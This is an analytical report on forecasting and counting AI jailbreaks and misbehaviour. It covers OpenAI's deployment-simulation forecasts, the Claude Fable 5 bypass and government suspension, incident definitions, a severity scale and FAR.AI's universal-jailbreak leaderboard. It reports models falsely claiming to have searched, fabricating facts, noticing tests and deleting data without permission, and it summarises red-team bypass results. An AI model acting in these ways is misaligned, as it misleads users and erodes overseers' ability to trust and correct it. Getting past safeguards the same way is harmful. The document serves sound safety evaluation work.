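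It also argues that some people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not bother today because the models can't yet do what they want, and that they could start once the models can. A developer that judges its safeguards by the public attacks it has seen would then overestimate them, even if nobody were stockpiling jailbreaks. Measuring how many hours a hired red team needs to find a jailbreak is less prone to this problem, because the team's members are paid to show what they can do.

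## How well pre-launch forecasts have matched behaviour after launch

Checking whether a pre-launch baseline predicted anything requires measuring the same thing again after release. This is hard with most safety scores because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts. A model that fails 10% of them will probably fail far less often in ordinary use, but the score doesn't show how much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how models behave in the real world. It cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

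In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use and then checking the forecast against what happened. The method covers ordinary failures, not jailbreaks, but it shows how much work it takes to check a baseline and how hard it can be to beat a simple guess.

### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the candidate model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. An automated grader with fixed instructions measures how often the known kinds occur, and those rates are the forecast. After release, they run the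 same grader on real conversations with the new model.

For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 to look something up and then ask a follow-up question. The researchers would keep the conversation through the follow-up, discard GPT-5.2's reply to it and have GPT-5.4 reply instead. If GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have run a search, that would count as one failure. Twenty such failures in 100,000 replies would give a forecast of 20 per 100,000.

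The simulation covers a single answer, so it leaves out how the user would react to the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, and models may behave better when they detect a test. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests.

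The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and traffic from OpenAI's coding tool and its interface for developers.

### The forecast for GPT-5.4

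The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before launch. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

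OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. According to the summary, the largest errors were roughly ten times the median. The largest for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, whose difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover only nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the real rate of a behaviour in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

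Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. This is a weakness of the test, but it accounts for much of the gap between the difficult prompts and the simulation. Without extremism, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the difficult prompts seven out of ten.

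Williams and colleagues also converted the difficult-prompt scores into forecast rates for GPT-5.4, using the relationship between scores and real rates for three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than these were in six of nine categories, and its average advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

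The other simple method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than this method in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). The table shows failures per 100,000 answers for seven of the categories.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
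| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted that it would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common. However, the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tool use about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that could not have been predicted by reusing the old rates.

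Some of the headline figures look less impressive when compared with simply using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's. Across all 20 categories, the published numbers give a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both the forecast and GPT-5.2's rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the forecast and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Some failures are hundreds of times more common than others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well.

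OpenAI argues that the important categories are those in which the rate changes a lot. In eight of the 11 categories where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the old rate. But choosing categories this way favours the simulation, because the old rate is off by at least that factor in all of them. A developer deciding whether to launch also doesn't yet know which rates will change that much.

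The forecasts the team filed before release did not clearly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures but not the comparison with the old rates, so its readers would probably overrate the method.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success, and only in hindsight. The researchers found that it would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They found no new kinds of misbehaviour in real GPT-5.4 conversations. They estimate that this check would have revealed any that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 answers, if the audit detects everything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

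### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model different things. To measure the first error, Williams and colleagues replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations, using GPT-5.4 to generate the answers again. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the failure rate must have come from the simulation. To measure the second error, they compared GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with its answers to conversations from the GPT-5.4 period.

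The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because their software generated answers differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate because web search results or files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. For coding work, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had enough information about the original files and results, a judge model could hardly tell simulated work from real work.

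Changes in what users asked mattered less, which is encouraging for forecasts of ordinary use. But for the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI was updating its instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in users' behaviour may explain only part of this variation. Anyone checking a forecast still has to fix the measurement period in advance, or they could pick the weeks that suit them. The team did this for GPT-5.4, choosing days 7 to 21 after release.

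### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

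The forecasts were surprisingly accurate given that the chats were two to three years old. However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a wide spread in a related analysis of five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they included little work of that kind.

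Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can show that a false statement was deliberate. In the paper's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They had no real failure rates from the other companies to check the results against, and they concede that a judge built on an OpenAI model may favour OpenAI's models. Outsiders can make forecasts this way, but they need the developer's data to check them.

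### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.5 card included forecasts based on real user conversations. By the GPT-5.6 card in July 2026, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The method depends on measuring the same way before and after release, so the GPT-5.5 forecast was never tested. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old procedure until it has checked the forecast. It says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future cards.

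In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected prohibited sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses about mental health to fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task.

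To estimate the changes, OpenAI replayed the same kind of conversations with both models and compared the two simulations. This is an improvement because any fault in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. But OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of tests, and at its threshold, about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. OpenAI also checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour.

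OpenAI roughly checked one of the card's forecasts. It simulated its employees' use of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding and predicted more serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, than with GPT-5.5. When it monitored real internal use, it saw an increase of similar size. The simulation replayed some work from employees already using an early version of the new model, which would have made the forecast easier.

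The model safety and alignment sections of the Astra card, published in September, don't compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened after launch. OpenAI reports a new simulation of internal coding work, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If newer models are better at recognising simulations, simulation will lose some of its advantage over conventional tests.

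### What a jailbreak forecast would need

The GPT-5.4 study supports the limited claim that a developer can forecast how often fairly common failures will occur among ordinary users, usually to within a small factor. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations might extend it to rarer failures, but Williams and colleagues leave that to future versions.

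Even with a larger sample, the method wouldn't be suitable for forecasting jailbreaks, because it replays past conversations. Some of these may contain jailbreak attempts, but the users wrote them for the old model and can't change tactics when the new one refuses. The sample also leaves out people who don't share data with OpenAI, a group that probably includes many serious attackers. None of the 20 categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking. The GPT-5.6 forecast covers what the model writes before the outer safeguards act. OpenAI calls the method a complement to red-teaming and tests jailbreaks separately.

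A developer could test jailbreak forecasts in a similar way by predicting, for example, how many hours experts would need to find a universal jailbreak for one kind of harm. Before launch, the developer would register the forecast, the product's exact version and safeguards, the testers' access and skill, and the definition of success. After launch, new testers would attack the product under the same conditions. The developer would need to keep a copy of the launch version for them, since later fixes could make even an accurate forecast look too pessimistic.

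One new team wouldn't be enough to test the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 40 hours on average, and the chance of success is the same in every hour. Even if the forecast were exactly right, one team in ten would succeed within about 4 hours, and one in ten would still be trying after 92. With ten independent teams, the average would fall within about 13 hours of the forecast roughly two times in three. Using ten teams would take about 400 hours of expert work for each kind of harm, which is little compared with the 9,000 hours that testers spent on GPT-5.

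A jailbreak forecast would also have to be more accurate than assuming that the new model is as hard to break as the last one. OpenAI couldn't show that its forecasts of ordinary failures were more accurate than a similar assumption of no change, even with 20 categories and about 700,000 conversations. A jailbreak forecast would produce far fewer data points per release, so it might take years of releases to show that it was any better.

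Someone other than the developer should also measure how accurate the forecasts are. OpenAI designed Deployment Simulation, chose the categories, supplied the grader and holds the data needed to check the forecasts. It registered its hypotheses publicly and reported corrections that weakened its case, which makes the results more credible. But a grader that misses half of all failures would miss about half both before and after launch, so the forecast could look accurate even though the true failure rate was twice the measured rate. An outside body could check for this if it had access to a sample of the real conversations.

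## What counts as a jailbreak incident after launch

Checking a pre-launch baseline against later events requires counting the jailbreaks that happened after launch. News reports use "jailbreak" for at least five different things, and the count for the same model can be large or zero depending on which one is counted.

The least demanding definition of an incident is a claim, such as a screenshot on social media of a model giving a forbidden answer. A claim becomes a reproduced bypass once someone else gets the same result, or the developer checks the evidence and accepts it. A universal bypass works across many prohibited requests. Misuse means someone has used a bypass for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a company's network, and harm means somebody suffered as a result. A case doesn't have to meet all of these definitions. It might involve criminals misusing a narrow bypass that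 no researcher has heard of, or a universal bypass that researchers have reproduced but no criminal ever uses.

The most useful unit for checking a baseline is the jailbreak incident, meaning a confirmed bypass of a released system's safeguards, whether or not it harmed anyone. Red teams look for bypasses before launch, so counting bypasses after launch measures the same thing. The number of harms is less comparable because it also depends on how many criminals use the product and how well their targets defend themselves. But people can still disagree about whether an answer bypassed anything important. In June 2026, such a disagreement led to one of the world's most capable models going offline for more than two weeks.

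### Claude Fable 5 before its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was for general use. When its classifiers detect a risky cybersecurity request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead.

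Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes these attempts to break the cyber safeguards before launch.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber requests; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
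| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser; also some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
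| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and expected them to withstand top experts for several days. Most attempts were on Opus 4.8, and the bounty hunters couldn't fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked. The institute was still testing at launch, and it warned against using its figures in hours to compare Fable 5 with other models.

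The institute therefore had a partial bypass of the launch safeguards when Fable 5 came out. If the bypass still worked on 9 June, a strict count of incidents would start at one, before the public had tried any jailbreaks. Anthropic could still say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because it uses the term only for one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. The bypass might have counted as universal under FAR.AI's threshold of three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, at least for single questions, but the card doesn't give the share of requests it worked on.

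### The Amazon report and the suspension

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

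On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users. The programmer Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, published the log of a script that called Fable 5 every minute until it failed at 9:59 p.m.

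The government had several reasons. According to a Reuters report in the newspaper Dawn, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Officials also thought the bypass itself was dangerous. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), an article based on unnamed sources, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped review the finding and believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away.

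An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly mattered that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, because the worry was what else people could get from a model as capable as Mythos if they got past its safeguards.

Distrust also played a part. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. One source told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access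 instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

A source close to Anthropic, however, says the company told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It argued that recalling models for such a jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

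### Weaker models, a new classifier and the return

Anthropic then tested whether other models could match what Fable 5 had done. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

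These are Anthropic's own tests, but an outside expert who read Amazon's report also sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and says Anthropic isn't paying her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. In an article that Willison quotes, she says the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, made requests that defenders make every day, and needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

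The comparison is good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker very little help, but weaker evidence about what a more ambitious attacker could have done with the same technique, which officials seem to have feared. The system card had already described a bypass that looks more serious, Trajectory Labs' exploit of Firefox through nearly the same safeguards. The exploit took days of expert work, so it is less useful to an ordinary criminal. None of the officials in these accounts cited it as a reason for the ban.

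Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the block may therefore barely hinder an attacker.

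On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access was due to start returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic has since changed which requests it permits. In the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says the new model will let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 would therefore probably not count as a bypass of Fable 5.1.

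### Five counts for one model

The table applies the five meanings of "jailbreak" to what is publicly known about Fable 5 between 9 June and 1 July.

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Public claims | At least two: Amazon's bypass, and a group's alleged use of it |
| Confirmed bypasses | At least one, Amazon's; Anthropic refers to other minor ones without giving a number |
| Universal bypasses | None, by Anthropic's definition |
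| Misuse | None confirmed |
| Harm | None known |

The number of confirmed bypasses also depends on how much the developer tries to block. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anyone who gets a harmless answer to one of these requests has still bypassed a safeguard, and Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this category. A wider margin makes the product safer but also creates more opportunities for bypasses, so incidents can become more common as the safeguards improve.

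### A scale for severity

One way around this problem is to grade jailbreaks before counting them. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale uses four scores to place a jailbreak at level 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

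| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to use it | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
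| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The scorer adds up the four numbers and converts the total into a level. If the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it gets level 0 even if it is public and easy to use. The scorer may raise the final level, for example if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it.

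Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would get level 0.

This is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first, but it is less suitable for tracking safeguards over time. If free tools catch up with a model next year, its ten serious jailbreaks at level 2 could all drop to level 0 without anyone improving the safeguards. A developer's scores could also improve because a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker protection. A record that uses the scale therefore needs the date of each score and the tools the scorer used for comparison.

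Anthropic also has an interest in how the scale works. Its main argument against the ban was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that argument would probably put Amazon's bypass at or near level 0 on Anthropic's own scale. The argument may still be right, and Amazon is one of the partners working on the draft. But some officials feared what else the technique might unlock, and the four scores capture little of that risk, although the level can be raised at the end.

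Who scores a report also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to be able to hear appeals.

### Claims that nobody has confirmed

During the ban, Fortune (2026) repeated a Semafor report that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor cited unnamed sources, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion is correct, the group misused Fable 5 within days of its release. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, and its longer account on 30 June doesn't mention the group. The allegation is serious, but outsiders don't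 have enough evidence to count it as misuse or dismiss it.

Press releases from security companies can be just as hard to use. AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company, claims in *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) to have obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. It doesn't give the number of attempts or mention any outside check of the answers. It's also unclear whether the 30 minutes were the time spent on the attack or the time since the model launched. The company also describes a "near-universal" weakness without saying how many kinds of request it tried.

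AIM Intelligence sells automated red-teaming and protection for AI systems, so it benefits from the publicity. The wire service that carried the release accepts no responsibility for its accuracy. Companies with similar interests reported some of the first-day jailbreaks of GPT-5, so the claim could still be true. It belongs in a list of claims until somebody confirms it.

### Jailbreaks missing from the count

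An outsider's count of jailbreak incidents can be too high if it includes unverified claims, but it will also miss incidents that are only reported privately. Amazon first reported its bypass to Anthropic alone, and the public heard about it only after Jassy brought it up on an unrelated call. Without that call, Anthropic might have fixed the weakness quietly, and an outsider would have counted no incidents in June.

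Contracts keep other reports private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies use bounty programmes that require researchers to keep their findings secret, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5. Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. By then, secrecy mostly prevents other people from counting them.

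Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes. Google points users to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a technique. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, are not neutral, because they are jailbreak researchers who want better treatment from developers.

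They also suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They don't show that this explains any particular company's silence.

After the ban, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay for reports. Better channels like this one can make a model look worse by increasing the number of reports, and a company that gives people no way to report jailbreaks could have the lowest count. Suppose 100 people a month find a working jailbreak and ten report it. If a new channel persuades another ten to report theirs, the number of reports doubles even though the model is no easier to break.

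People who misuse a jailbreak have even less reason to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A developer can find such misuse only if its monitoring detects it or someone else reports it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks, but an attack that resembles routine security work may go unnoticed.

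### Databases and threat reports

Each public source records a different part of the jailbreak incidents that occur after launch. The AI Incident Database lists events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. It is built largely from news coverage, so it is likely to include heavily reported events but would usually omit a bypass that a researcher reports privately and the developer fixes.

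Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on misuse they have detected. These are better evidence than a screenshot because the company can see what the account did. But they cover only selected cases and leave out any misuse the company missed. Some cases involve no jailbreak, since a criminal may use a model to translate a message or debug a program without bypassing any safeguard. Adding up the cases would therefore give neither the number of jailbreaks nor the amount of misuse.

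The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has collected reports of vulnerabilities in ordinary software since 1988, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. It depends on developers choosing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to also publish how many jailbreaks each model has had, how severe they were and how long each fix took.

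Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many attempts were made. Anthropic's public bounty had two successes in about 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%. No such figure exists for Fable 5 after its release. If a model had 20 incidents in a month, the success rate would be 0.2% with 10,000 attempts and 0.0002% with ten million. The developer can count the requests its classifiers block, but that total includes harmless requests and leaves out attacks the classifiers didn't recognise.

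## Whether documented findings lower the number of incidents

Counting jailbreak incidents after a launch doesn't show how many the red team prevented. That would require knowing how many the same model would have had without red-team testing, which nobody can observe.

Documented findings could also lower the number of incidents in two ways, through the fixes or through publication. Suppose a model would have 50 incidents in its first year without any red-teaming, 30 if the developer fixed the findings but kept them secret, and 28 if it fixed and published them. Testing and fixing would have prevented 20 incidents, and publication another two. If there were 35 incidents with publication instead of 28, publication would have caused five, but the programme as a whole would still look successful compared with the original 50.

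According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), publication is most likely to help attackers when an attack also works on other models, or when people have downloaded the model and nobody can patch their copies. A published finding could therefore cause incidents at a competitor that hasn't fixed the flaw, even if it does no harm to the company that has. An attacker who fails on one chatbot can also try another, so some of the 20 prevented incidents may have happened on another company's model instead.

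### Users, attackers and budgets

In practice, researchers have to compare different models. Suppose a heavily tested model has 100 million users and 30 incidents in a year, while an untested one has 1 million users and 3 incidents.

| Measure | Heavily tested model | Untested model |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 3 |
| Incidents per million users | 0.3 | 3 |
| People who tried to jailbreak it | 10,000 | 1,000 |
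| Incidents per thousand such people | 3 | 3 |

The tested model looks ten times worse by raw count but ten times better per user. If we also knew how many people had tried to jailbreak each model, and those numbers matched the third row, the two models would look equally safe.

Even the last comparison could mislead, because attackers differ in skill. A model that can find serious software flaws is more worth jailbreaking than one that can't, so it probably attracts better attackers. If it has the same number of incidents per attacker as a weaker model, its safeguards may well be stronger. Publicity also affects how many jailbreaks are reported. Several groups attacked GPT-5 on its first day, while an obscure model could be much easier to break and go months without a reported jailbreak.

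Developers also test models more heavily when they consider them dangerous, which makes testing look less effective than it is. Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, who die more often even if the drug helps.

A large safety budget can make documented findings look more effective than they are. A company that can pay for extensive red-teaming can usually also pay for good classifiers, monitoring and people to investigate suspicious accounts. Its model might have few incidents even if the engineers never read the red team's report. A researcher could adjust for the number of users fairly easily, but developers rarely publish their safety budgets, and nobody knows how many attackers there are.

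Published records come only from organisations that chose to share them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) notes that most organisations have strong reasons not to share their findings, which may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about their systems. If companies with good results publish more, published records will correlate with fewer incidents even if publication prevents none. Companies also undercount incidents, and one with a good reporting channel will hear about more jailbreaks.

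A full-text search of arXiv, a server for research preprints, found no study linking red-team records to later incident counts, so this section relies on indirect evidence. Such a study may exist, because the search was a single query and didn't cover news sites, medical literature or incident databases. But it would be hard to do, because developers don't publish comparable records and nobody keeps a comparable count of incidents for each model.

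### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Running the same attacks on every model removes the differences in users and attackers. FAR.AI's test did this with 1,500 attacks, according to the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). A program made 1,000 of them by combining 67 building blocks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Within a domain, an attack first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both rounds then had to work on at least three-quarters of the full set of 72. An attack that passed all three rounds in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

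| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks that were universal (of 500) | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

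The expert's attacks were far more efficient, and 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But they mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93.

For the two models that resisted every attack, the usual calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of random attacks that would work, assuming the attacks are independent. At that limit, an attacker would need about 330 tries on average, roughly 21 times the 16 or so needed for Grok 4.5. The dollar figures differ by a factor of more than 240, so the rest of the gap must come from other parts of the cost estimate, such as the price of each attempt. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost change the figures but not the ranking.

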